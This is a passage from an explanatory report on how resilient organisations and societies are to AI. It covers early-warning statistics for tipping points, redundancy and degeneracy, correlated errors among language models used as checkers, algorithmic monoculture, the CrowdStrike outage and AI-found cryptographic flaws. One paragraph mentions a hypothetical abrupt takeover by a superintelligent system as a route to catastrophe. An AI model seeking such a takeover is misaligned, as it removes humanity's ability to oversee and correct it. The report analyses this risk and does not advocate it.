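In the simplest case, the benefits office's 1,500-claim loss came from an outage of the AI service it relies on to assess claims. Everyone agrees on the state to return to, so engineering resilience is the right thing to measure, and the lost area can guide spending. If the office keeps enough trained clerks to process another 200 claims a day by hand, the initial drop is 40 points instead of 60, and the loss falls to 1,000 claims. If it instead pays for faster repairs and recovers in three days, the loss falls to 900.

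The office can also improve by this measure while becoming more fragile. As outages get shorter, managers stop replacing clerks who retire, and after some years nobody remembers how to assess a claim without the software. A two-day outage is a minor nuisance, but if the supplier goes bankrupt, the office may be unable to restore service for months.

In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (German Informatics Society, 2025), Schön, Hoffmann and Becker describe this danger in farming, fisheries and waste management. They argue that essential systems often owe their resilience to diversity and redundancy, which people tend to remove when they optimise for short-term efficiency. Reliance on AI advice may also displace local knowledge of soils, crops or fish stocks, and leave people worse off if the advice stops. A food security expert told them that over-reliance on any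 one technique reduces "your own inherent resilience", and recommended a variety of crops and methods.

The mechanism closely resembles the one in Holling's grasslands, where a manager raises one kind of output and loses variety that nobody was counting. The evidence that AI is already having this effect is much weaker. Schön and colleagues reviewed the literature without a systematic protocol and interviewed six experts, two for each case study, whose comments they present as illustrations, not proof. They did not measure resilience before and after a farm or a recycling plant adopted AI. An office or a farm could test its own resilience fairly easily by switching the system off for a day and seeing what people could still do.

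A slow change in hiring is harder to classify. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) summarises a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former US commerce secretary. The report found about 1.5 million fewer US white-collar jobs than the 2005 to 2019 growth trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. Most of the gap came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs.

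To treat this as a loss of service, an analyst would need to know the normal level, which is in dispute. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, by Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's own chief economist, finds a gap of about 3 million by extending the trend from 2015 to 2019, when white-collar employment grew by a steady 1.9% a year. The longer baseline sets a lower normal level because it includes the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis. The choice between these two reasonable baselines can double the estimated loss, regardless of how much of it AI caused.

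The cause is also uncertain. The report's researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Evidence from graduates points more directly to AI. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among the new graduates most exposed to AI. But Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI. Fortune (2026) reported figures from the consultancy PwC in which companies that use AI heavily were adding staff faster than the least exposed ones, though perhaps mainly senior staff.

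Hiring might have a second valley. Firms could stop taking on juniors because AI does routine work, find few experienced people ten years later, and then rely on AI even more. The November report warns that young workers may miss the experience they need to advance. A fall in hiring alone is not a regime shift, but it would start to look like one if the original cause went away, for instance because AI services became expensive, and firms still did not go back to training juniors. If hiring rose again along the path by which it had fallen, there would have been only one valley, whose lowest point had moved.

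Neither of Holling's measures deals well with a moving valley, because the old level may never return and there may be no ridge to stay clear of. Hillebrand's warning about small changes that add up is more useful because it draws attention to how large the change has become and who bears it. It also leaves open what people want to preserve, which need not be the old pattern of employment. In an essay that Irwin and Brown cite, Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three US presidents, argues for preserving full employment by using revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in care, teaching and public services. An economy that lost 1.5 million office jobs and gained as many in nurseries and care homes would not have returned to its previous state, but it could still meet Sperling's goal.

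## Early-warning signals of regime shifts

Ecologists can rarely say where a threshold lies, so some look for signs that a system is approaching one. In Holling's picture, the valley often becomes flatter before the ball escapes, so the ball rolls back more slowly after each small push. An observer might notice this without knowing where the ridge is. Marten Scheffer and colleagues launched a research programme on this idea with *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), which proposed looking for the same few statistical signs in ecosystems, the climate and financial markets. If the signs worked for societies too, officials could learn that AI was wearing down public trust or the job market before anyone had agreed how much wear was too much.

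### Critical slowing down

Close to the bottom of a valley, the pull back towards normal is roughly proportional to the distance from it. Let x be the system's deviation from normal, λ its return rate, and σ the strength of the small random shocks that keep disturbing it. Then

dx = −λx dt + σ dW

where dW is a fresh random push at every instant. If the pushes stopped, a deviation would shrink as exp(−λt), and 37% of it would be left after a time 1/λ, the recovery time. As the valley flattens, λ falls towards zero and the recovery time grows without limit. This is critical slowing down, which physicists first found in magnets near the temperature at which they lose their magnetism.

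Observers usually cannot measure λ directly, but from a series of measurements they can calculate two statistics that depend on it. The first is the lag-one autocorrelation, the correlation between each measurement and the one before it. For measurements taken a time Δt apart, it equals exp(−λΔt), the fraction of any deviation that survives from one measurement to the next. The second is the variance. Random pushes add σ² to it per unit of time, and the pull towards normal removes 2λ times its current value, so it settles at σ²/(2λ).

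If λ falls from 1 to 0.1 per day, the autocorrelation between daily measurements rises from 0.37 to 0.90, and the variance grows tenfold, from 0.5σ² to 5σ². In practice, analysts first subtract any slow trend from the record. They then calculate both indicators in a sliding window, often half as long as the record, and test whether the indicators keep rising. Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012) point out in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* that many monitoring programmes deliberately space their samples to avoid autocorrelation, which removes the signal that analysts need.

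The slow pasture from the previous section shows how the indicators can mislead. If its tipping level rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and nothing else changes, the autocorrelation between yearly measurements climbs from 0.45 to 0.82, as the theory predicts. But if fertiliser also speeds up regrowth tenfold over the same period, recovery gets faster and the autocorrelation drops to 0.14. Ecologists call this critical speeding up. In their review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes (2026) therefore advise analysts to test for trends in both directions unless they understand the mechanism well enough to predict the direction.

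### Which shifts give warning

Critical slowing down occurs before one kind of regime shift, in which a slow change gradually weakens the system's tendency to return to its current state. A rancher who adds a few sheep every year may cause such a shift, and the grass may recover more and more slowly before it collapses.

A large random shock can push the ball over the ridge while the valley keeps its shape. The drought that killed 30% of the grass in the fast pasture did this. Since λ had not changed, the earlier record would have contained no warning. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes class most coral reef collapses as shock-driven, because they usually follow heatwaves, storms or disease.

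An unlucky run of ordinary shocks can have the same effect, and the expected wait for one grows with exp(ΔV/σ²), where ΔV is the depth of the valley. If σ² doubles, an exponent of 10 falls to 5 and the wait becomes about 150 times shorter. The variance of the system's state also doubles, which looks like slowing down even though λ is constant. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes count this as a false alarm. They are right that the valley is not eroding, but a manager would be wrong to ignore the signal, because the danger has still risen. An autocorrelation that stays flat while the variance climbs is a clue that the shocks have grown.

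Finally, conditions can change too fast for the system to keep up. The valley moves sideways, and the ball ends up on the wrong side of the ridge even though the valley was never shallow. Firms might retrain their staff successfully if the work changed over twenty years, but not over two. Slowing down does not precede this kind of shift. *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) proposes other signals for it, using toy data and simulations of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation.

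Even slow erosion can be too fast for early-warning indicators to detect. In *Conditions for Skilful Spatial and Temporal Tipping Point Early Warning Signals*, Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026) simulated thousands of systems, some approaching a tipping point and others holding steady, and tested whether the indicators could tell them apart. Indicators calculated over time worked only if the system responded about ten times faster than the pressure on it changed. Indicators that compared many places at a single moment worked under faster-changing pressure, until the two speeds were about equal, but only if the places influenced one another weakly. Neither method worked when the pressure changed quickly and the places were tightly linked.

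### Lakes and false alarms

The theory has passed some tests. When Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a Wisconsin lake, variance and autocorrelation rose before the lake's food web shifted. But the experimenters knew they were pushing the lake towards a change. Researchers who work from old records often choose ones that end in a collapse, and random fluctuations just before a collapse are likely to have been large. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes found that researchers have rarely tested the signals on events that had not yet happened.

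False alarms can also be systematic. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, took twelve smooth curves, including straight lines, exponential growth and S-shaped growth, and added two kinds of random noise to each. None of these systems can tip, yet 11 of the 24 combinations showed rising variance and autocorrelation. The steeper the curve, the more widely the values in a window are spread and the more each resembles its neighbour. Subtracting the trend removed all 11 false alarms, as well as an apparent warning in the record of global surface temperature. Jäger and Füllsack left open whether it can also remove genuine signals. Raw figures on AI use or AI-assisted fraud would be especially prone to such false alarms, because they often climb steeply.

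The most thorough test on lakes is less encouraging. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, studied plankton in nine lakes, from Windermere in England to Kasumigaura in Japan. They first checked which abrupt changes fitted the theory, which requires two distinct states and a return path that differs from the outward one. Only four of the 18 plankton communities (two per lake) did. They then tested the indicators on 44 time series that led up to such a transition and 242 that did not.

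O'Brien and colleagues gave each method the data cleaning that suited it best on the transitioning lakes, so the results overstate the methods' accuracy. Even so, the best approach, which combined several kinds of plankton, classified only 59% of monthly series and 71% of yearly ones correctly, and the uncertainty around both figures included 50%. The common sliding-window method, applied to one kind of plankton at a time, classified only 29% of yearly series correctly. A neural network called EWSNet correctly identified 92% of the monthly series that were heading for a transition, but only 20% of those that were not. At those rates, it would raise about 40 correct alarms and 194 false ones across all 286 series. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) also reports a negative result, for the collapse of honey bee colonies.

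### Predicting attacks on pictures

The best test of early-warning signals in human behaviour comes from r/place, a game in which Reddit gave its users a blank shared canvas. Each user could recolour one pixel and then had to wait five minutes before recolouring another. In 2022, 10.4 million people made 160 million changes in three and a half days. Communities drew about 10,900 pictures, defended them, and often drew over their neighbours'.

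In *Interpretable Early Warnings using Machine Learning in an Online Game-experiment*, Falmagne, Stephenson and Levin (2025) treated the sudden loss of a picture as a transition. Every five minutes, they compared each picture with its usual appearance over the previous three hours. They recorded a transition when more than 35% of the pixels differed and this share was six times its recent average. Some pictures soon recovered, so not every transition was a lasting regime shift.

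The researchers trained a model on 80% of the pictures, using seven hours of history for measures such as the number of attacks, the arrival of new users and the speed of repairs. On the remaining pictures, it detected half of the transitions due within 20 minutes, with a false-positive rate of 3.7%. It did far better than variance, the best of the standard indicators they tried. A model trained on the 2022 event was only slightly less accurate on the 2023 one, although the canvas, colours and length of the game had changed.

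A false-positive rate of 3.7% still produces many false alarms when transitions are rare. If a picture lasts for all of the roughly 1,000 five-minute steps and falls once, four steps lie in the 20 minutes before it falls. The model flags two of those four, but also about 37 of the other 996, so only about one alarm in twenty is right. Volunteers guarding a picture could tolerate this because checking it takes seconds, but it would be unworkable for a government that restricted AI products after every alarm.

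The model's 20-minute warnings were no better than chance for 27% of transitions, and its one-hour warnings were no better than chance for 38%. The warning signs varied. Some pictures recovered more slowly before a transition, while others had recently been recovering faster. Simple pictures were more at risk, as were those whose communities usually undid new changes.

An early version of the model used calm periods to predict transitions, because the definition of a transition required a calm period beforehand. Falmagne and colleagues noticed this and changed the data. They had thousands of comparable pictures to learn from and a second event on which to check the result. An analyst studying a country has only one history to work with and might never discover the same mistake.

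### Could AI erode a society slowly?

The signals can help with AI only if the harm gradually weakens resilience before a collapse. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two routes to a permanent catastrophe. On the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, destroys humanity's prospects. This would be a shock to the rest of society, and statistics on trust or employment would give no warning of it. The paper defends the alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse", just as the valley flattens before a push in the ecological model.

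Her scenario is set in 2040. Fake media have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break in through household devices, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs. Each problem makes the others worse. She also describes a loop in which governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance. Such a loop could keep a society from returning to its earlier state.

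The scenario is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh leaves estimating the critical thresholds to other work. Her hypothesis also requires damage to build up faster than institutions repair it. A fraud wave might instead lead banks to improve their checks, leaving society better prepared for the next one. Both accounts are coherent, and only measurements over time could show which is closer to the truth.

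Thomä and Caldecott (2026) begin to list what such measurements might cover in *Silicon Boundaries*, a report from the University of Oxford and the research group Theia Finance Labs. They define silicon boundaries as thresholds at which the contribution of AI and related technologies to societal instability outweighs their benefits, and warn that crossing them may trigger irreversible tipping points. They base the concept on the planetary boundaries of environmental science, which set safe limits for the climate, fresh water and other natural systems. The project's web page (Oxford Sustainable Finance Group, *Silicon Boundaries*) lists 45 boundaries in nine categories, including political stability, health and the reliability of information.

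None of the 45 has a numerical value yet. Thomä and Caldecott say the science "is not settled", and according to the project page, the thresholds depend on how people use the technology, what safeguards exist and how society responds. Better regulation can move a boundary further away, and weaker institutions can bring it closer. The two researchers rightly argue that uncertainty about the boundaries does not mean they don't exist, but it does not show that they exist either.

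The definition also conflates harms exceeding benefits with crossing a tipping point. Suppose the benefit of using an amount u of some AI service is 10u and the harm is u². The harm exceeds the benefit above u = 10, but nothing abrupt happens there. A society that has reached 11 can go back to 9 and be better off. A society might also slide into a state it cannot leave while the benefits still look larger than the harms. Finding where harms exceed benefits is useful for policy, but it does not show that there is a tipping point.

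Early warning may still be possible when a threshold moves. Critical slowing down is appealing mainly because an observer can watch a system's recovery without knowing where its threshold is. But the threshold must move slowly compared with the recovery, and the observer needs enough data to measure the recovery.

### What a monitor would need

Suppose a bank, a polling company and a statistics office each want to know whether their part of society is recovering more slowly than it used to. The recovery times in this table are guesses. The last column shows how long a record each would need before and after the change to detect a doubling of the recovery time.

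| Series | Recovery time | Sampling | Autocorrelation at first | After recovery time doubles | Record needed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted frauds at a bank | 5 days | Daily | 0.82 | 0.90 | 9 months each |
| Trust in public institutions | 6 months | Monthly | 0.85 | 0.92 | 27 years each |
| Hiring of new graduates | 3 years | Quarterly | 0.92 | 0.96 | About 150 years each |

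The standard error of an autocorrelation ρ estimated from n observations is roughly √((1 − ρ²)/n), and the last column gives the record length at which the change is twice its standard error. This is 50 to 55 recovery times in each case. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes report a guideline of at least 30 to 50 observations per window, but that is enough only to calculate the indicators, and detecting a doubling here takes several hundred. A larger slowdown would be detectable sooner, but there might be little time left to act by then.

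Sampling more often helps only up to a point. With yearly polls, the polling company would need about 137 years of data on each side of the change. Monthly polls would cut this to 27 years, but weekly polls would only cut it to about 25, because polling more often doesn't give people's trust more occasions to fall and recover.

The bank has the most promising series, but counting reported losses could mislead it, because a new right to refunds may bring in more reports without any change in crime. Attempted fraud is a better measure, provided the bank's detection methods stay the same. The bank also has to subtract the effects of weekly cycles, paydays and growth in customer numbers to find the baseline. Unlike algae, fraudsters may also change their behaviour once the bank responds.

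A change in a poll's sampling error can be mistaken for slowing down. Suppose trust fluctuates with a variance of 4 squared percentage points, and sampling error in a poll of 1,000 people adds 2.5. This random error weakens the measured correlation between one month and the next, so a true autocorrelation of 0.85 appears as 0.52. If the company then doubles its sample to 2,000 people, the error variance halves and the measured autocorrelation rises to 0.65, even though the public has not changed.

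The baseline for hiring is in dispute. Subtracting the recent fall in white-collar hiring as a trend may remove the change that matters, while leaving it in risks the false alarms that Jäger and Füllsack found. Comparing hundreds of towns at one moment would avoid the 150-year wait. But towns share interest rates and national employers, and their firms may buy AI from the same few suppliers, so they could be too closely connected for the comparison to work.

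All of these calculations assume that AI changes conditions gradually. Under the ten-to-one rule from Clarke and colleagues' simulations, the pressure on trust would have to build up over at least five years, and the pressure on hiring over at least thirty. But a new model that can imitate any voice during a live call might change a bank's situation in a week. The fraud counts from before and after its release would describe two different systems, and the bank could not have predicted the release from the earlier counts. The bank also could not work out how often its alarm was false, because that release happens only once.

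If someone can safely disturb a system on purpose, timing its recovery directly is quicker. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes call a fall in the measured return rate the most direct sign of an approaching tipping point. The benefits office that relies on AI could repeat the one-day switch-off test every three months and record how long its output takes to return to normal. If that took two days in spring and six in winter, the managers would know within a year that recovery had slowed.

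## Redundancy, diversity and degeneracy

A benefits office that uses an AI service to assess claims can prepare for an outage by renting a second copy of the same software or by keeping enough trained clerks to assess urgent claims by hand. The second copy is an example of redundancy, in which a spare component does the same job in the same way. The clerks are an example of degeneracy, in which structurally different components can do the same job when needed. Diversity is variety among components, whether or not they can replace one another, so an office that employs clerks and cooks is diverse even though the cooks cannot assess claims.

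In biology, degeneracy is the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function, as Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally defined it in a 2001 review. *Networked buffering* recounts the many examples they found, from proteins to the nervous system. *A probabilistic and context-dependent cell culture modelling framework for regulatory toxicology* gives another example. A cell can make ATP, the molecule that powers it, by glycolysis or by oxidative phosphorylation. Only oxidative phosphorylation needs oxygen, so a muscle cell that runs short of oxygen can keep making ATP by glycolysis, although it gets much less energy from each molecule of sugar. A second set of the oxygen-dependent machinery would not give the cell this protection, because both sets would stop without oxygen.

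*Network, degeneracy and bow tie*, a paper on the immune system, compares a boat with two engines to one with sails and oars. Dirty fuel can stop both engines, but a calm day stops only the sails. The drawback is that rowing is slow. Degenerate components, such as sails and oars, overlap only partly in what they can do, and the substitute is often worse than the component it replaces.

### The arithmetic of a shared cause

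Suppose a hospital has three backup generators, and each fails to start one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with probability 0.01³, or one in a million.

Now suppose that a tenth of each generator's failures come from something that stops all three, such as contaminated fuel in a shared tank. This is a common-cause failure. Let p be the probability that one generator fails and β the share of its failures that have a common cause. Then

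P(all three fail) ≈ βp + [(1 − β)p]³

The first term is 0.001 and the second is about 0.0000007, so the hospital loses all its backup power about one time in a thousand. The shared tank makes this a thousand times more likely.

A fourth generator on the same tank would barely reduce the risk, because it would shrink only the second term. Adding generators cannot cut the risk below β times the risk with one generator, so the improvement here is at most tenfold. Separate tanks would reduce the risk further, to about one in ten thousand if they cut β from 10% to 1%.

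The hospital will find it hard to measure β. To be 95% confident that joint failures are rarer than one in a thousand, it would need about 3,000 tests without a joint failure, which would take 250 years at one test a month. Confirming one in a million would take about three million tests. The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli made the same point about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. At the reliability such software needs, experiments cannot show that separately written versions fail independently, and they found the other arguments for independence too weak to justify assuming it.

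### Programs written apart that fail together

Software engineers had hoped that programs written separately would fail independently. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. Knight and Leveson (1985) tested whether such versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Across a million tests, each version was extremely reliable, but several versions failed on the same test substantially more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

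The programs failed together because the programmers had found the same things hard, not because they had copied one another. Suppose 2% of inputs are hard, each programmer has an even chance of getting any hard input wrong, and nobody errs on the rest. Each program then fails on 1% of inputs. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.01% of inputs. Instead, they fail together on a quarter of the hard ones, or 0.5% of all inputs, which is 50 times as often. Eckhardt and Lee showed that, in general, the probability that two such programs fail together is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of difficulty across inputs, so failures are independent only if every input is equally hard.

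Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They tried 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed an entry test. On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies, writing in different languages, made this same mistake.

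Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and Ron and colleagues recommend it. Their data show that voting removed individual programs' mistakes but had almost no effect on the shared one. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, but no trio failed more than 419 times, because the other two members could outvote it. About 68% of the trios never failed, and the rest averaged about 416 failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that three-version groups achieved 43% of the reliability gain that independent failures would bring, and less than 30% when one model wrote all the versions.

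### When the spares are people

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure for three reasons. Extra guards add complexity and new sources of common failure, since any guard may be working for the attackers. Each guard may leave the work to the others. And managers who feel well protected may take more risks.

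In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards and found support for two of the three mechanisms. A simulation can show that a mechanism is coherent, but not how often real guards behave that way. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, Bunn (2004) agreed that guards are unlike spare machine parts because they affect one another's performance. He added that the problem arises wherever someone must decide how many people to assign to a safety-critical task.

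Adding a second person to check an AI's decisions can reduce the number of errors caught if each checker relies on the other. Suppose one clerk at a benefits office catches 90% of the software's errors. Two clerks who each catch 90% and make independent mistakes would together catch 99%. But if each relaxes because a colleague is also checking, and catches only 60%, together they catch 84%, fewer than one careful clerk would. If both clerks catch the same share of errors, the second helps only when that share is above about 68%.

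### When everyone uses the same algorithm

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where one disease can ruin a whole region's harvest if every field holds the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that relying on the same algorithm can do harm even without a shock that hits every user at once.

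In their model, two firms, in random order, each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own recruiter or an algorithm that is more accurate than either recruiter but gives both firms the same ranking. Suppose there are three candidates, one excellent and two equally poor. A recruiter ranks the excellent one first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The algorithm's figures are 65%, 20% and 15%.

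If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the excellent candidate whenever the algorithm ranks her in the top two, which happens 85% of the time. If both use recruiters, the first firm hires her 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm's recruiter independently compares her with the remaining poor candidate and prefers her 70% of the time, so one of the firms hires her 88% of the time overall. The firms do better with recruiters, even though each recruiter is less accurate than the algorithm, because the recruiters make different mistakes.

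Yet neither firm has a reason to keep its recruiter. Switching to the algorithm raises a firm's chance of hiring her from 44% to 47.5% if the rival uses a recruiter, and from 42.25% to 42.5% if the rival uses the algorithm. Both firms therefore switch, and each ends up with a 42.5% chance instead of the 44% it had when both used recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that switching can leave both firms worse off in this way under fairly general conditions, although an algorithm that was accurate enough would leave both better off.

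Raghavan later co-wrote a defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). Hedden and Raghavan examine the fear that a shared algorithm could shut some applicants out of every job. They reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one under any system, and that an applicant the first firm passes over may be the second firm's best remaining choice. They add that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and correct. They concede that varied algorithms gather more information, but suggest that a vendor could combine several into one, if that proves practical. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no grave risk to overall welfare in one model of a hiring market.

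These are good replies about ordinary hiring, but they have little bearing on shocks. If a faulty update makes the shared algorithm reject every applicant with a foreign degree, those applicants can still find work at firms that use their own methods. If every firm uses the algorithm, they will be without work until somebody notices the fault.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

Buying from several AI companies would help if their models failed on different questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one collection of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, and so did more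 accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs.

Random guessing is a lenient standard, since some wrong answers would tempt anybody. Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that any such measurement depends on what the researcher counts as independence and on which models and questions are in the sample. These choices matter for deciding whether the models are unusually alike, but they matter less to someone who wants a second opinion, because a shared error does the same damage whether it comes from similar training or a hard question.

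Later studies measured how much a second opinion is worth. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

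k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, this comes to 2.2. Adding judges of the same kind could never raise it above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about one time in eleven.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern on a law test. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of 15 models answered correctly, but a majority vote was correct on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

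The strongest models share the most errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two responses was better. Judges from the GPT, Claude and Grok families were each right 91% to 93% of the time on the main test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The correlation between the errors of leading models and those of much weaker open-weight models was only 0.07.

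These figures allow a rough estimate of what happens when one model checks another. Suppose the benefits office's model approves or rejects 10,000 claims and gets 8% of them wrong. A second model decides each claim separately, and a clerk looks at every disagreement. The accuracies and correlations in the first and third rows come from Hossain and colleagues' test:

| Checking model | Errors caught, of 800 | Errors missed | Correct decisions sent to a clerk |
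|---|---|---|---|
| Another leading model (8% wrong, correlation 0.56) | 324 | 476 | 324 |
| An equally accurate model with independent errors | 736 | 64 | 736 |
| A weaker model (34% wrong, correlation 0.07) | 438 | 362 | 3,038 |

The second leading model misses more than seven times as many errors as an independent one would. The weaker model is much less accurate than the leading one but catches more errors. However, it also sends clerks nine times as many correct decisions to review. A dissimilar checker is therefore most useful where a missed error does a lot of harm and a second look takes little work.

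Agreement between two leading models is also weak evidence that a third is safe or accurate. Kim and colleagues found that a model that grades others overrates those less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marks the mistakes it shares with them as correct. An evaluator can correct for this by having people check a sample of the grades. For a benefits claim, it would also help to have an ordinary program calculate the payment from the legal rules and to let the claimant appeal, since the claimant knows facts that no model was given.

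### A faulty update and a flaw in the mathematics

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to Falcon, a program that runs deep inside Windows computers to detect attacks. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. These were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then many computers could not stay on long enough to download a repair, and technicians had to fix them by hand.

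A hospital with a spare Windows server in another city could lose both servers if both ran Falcon. Macs and Linux machines did not crash. As with Sagan's guards, the common cause was something the victims had added for protection, in this case security software. CrowdStrike afterwards promised to release such updates in stages, so that a fault would appear on a few machines before it reached the rest. Staged release gives identical computers some of the benefit of diversity without requiring anyone to buy different ones.

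The second case involves mathematics that very different machines share. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods the internet relies on while testing unreleased models. The companies said the flaws had always existed and did not immediately endanger the public, but did not name the algorithms. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had already confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and related to algorithms in current use.

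Copies give no protection against a flaw in the algorithm they share. A bank may have data centres on three continents with equipment from three manufacturers, but if they all use the same algorithm, an attack that works on one will work on all. A different algorithm may help. The companies are moving their own systems to the US government's post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027. Cryptographers designed these standards to withstand future quantum computers, using different mathematics that does not have the newly found weaknesses.

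But a different algorithm can have its own flaws. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had reported that researchers using its model Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme built for the post-quantum era. A separate Anthropic paper describes theoretical weaknesses in two of the replacement algorithms. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'*, reports that these weaknesses are not serious enough to stop anyone from using the two algorithms, and that the US National Security Agency has announced no plan to abandon the one it has adopted. However, the same AI models can search both the old mathematics and the new for flaws, so two algorithms with unrelated designs may both be broken in the same year because attackers' tools improved.

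An organisation can combine an old and a new algorithm so that an attacker has to break both. It can also build its systems so that engineers can replace an algorithm quickly, an approach called cryptographic agility. The NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) treats this as part of the move to the new standards, and Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, calls it a better measure of readiness than faith in any single algorithm. But switching algorithms protects only what the organisation encrypts afterwards, and does not make messages that someone has already copied any harder to read.

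### What diversity costs

A second, different system can also give attackers a second way in. Suppose a company has two remote-login systems from different makers. Each has a 1% chance per year of a break-in and a 1% chance of a long outage, all independent. The effect of having both depends on how the company connects them:

| Arrangement | Chance of a break-in | Chance that nobody can log in |
|---|---|---|
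| One system | 1% | 1% |
| Staff can use either system | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Staff must pass both systems | 0.01% | 1.99% |

Diversity here protects either access or secrecy at the expense of the other. A hospital might accept more risk of a break-in so that doctors can always open patients' records, while a laboratory that stores the weights of a dangerous AI model might accept more outages to keep them secret.

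Using many different systems also divides the attention of the people who look for faults. Cryptographers trust an algorithm when many experts have tried and failed to break it, and each of a hundred private ciphers would get much less scrutiny than a common standard. Hedden and Raghavan make a similar point about discrimination, that auditors can examine one hiring algorithm more thoroughly than fifty. In cryptography, it therefore makes more sense to have two or three well-tested algorithms based on different mathematics than for every organisation to invent its own.

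Redundancy and diversity also cost money. Coding agents have made extra versions of a program cheap to write, but people still have to maintain them and work out which is correct when their results differ. With a second AI supplier, the benefits office would have to pay for another contract and more training, and the supplier might rent computers from the same cloud company as the first. Clerks can assess only 200 claims a day, compared with the software's 1,000, but they do not depend on the software or its supplier. They need regular practice, which the office has to pay for even in years when nothing goes wrong.

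## How networks withstand random failure and targeted attack

If the benefits office's two AI suppliers rent computers from the same cloud company, a fault at that company can stop both. Thousands of other organisations may also depend on it, some without knowing it. Network scientists study such problems by drawing each component as a point (a node) and each connection as a line (a link). A node's degree is its number of links, and a hub is a node whose degree is far above average. Atlanta's airport is a hub, and closing it would disrupt many more journeys than closing a small regional airport.

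### Losing nodes at random and losing the hubs

In *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000) compared two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In one, they placed the links at random, so most nodes had close to the mean of four links. They grew the other one node at a time, with each new node more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. This produces a scale-free network, in which the share of nodes with k links falls as a power of k (here k⁻³). Most nodes have few links, but a small number are hubs with very many.

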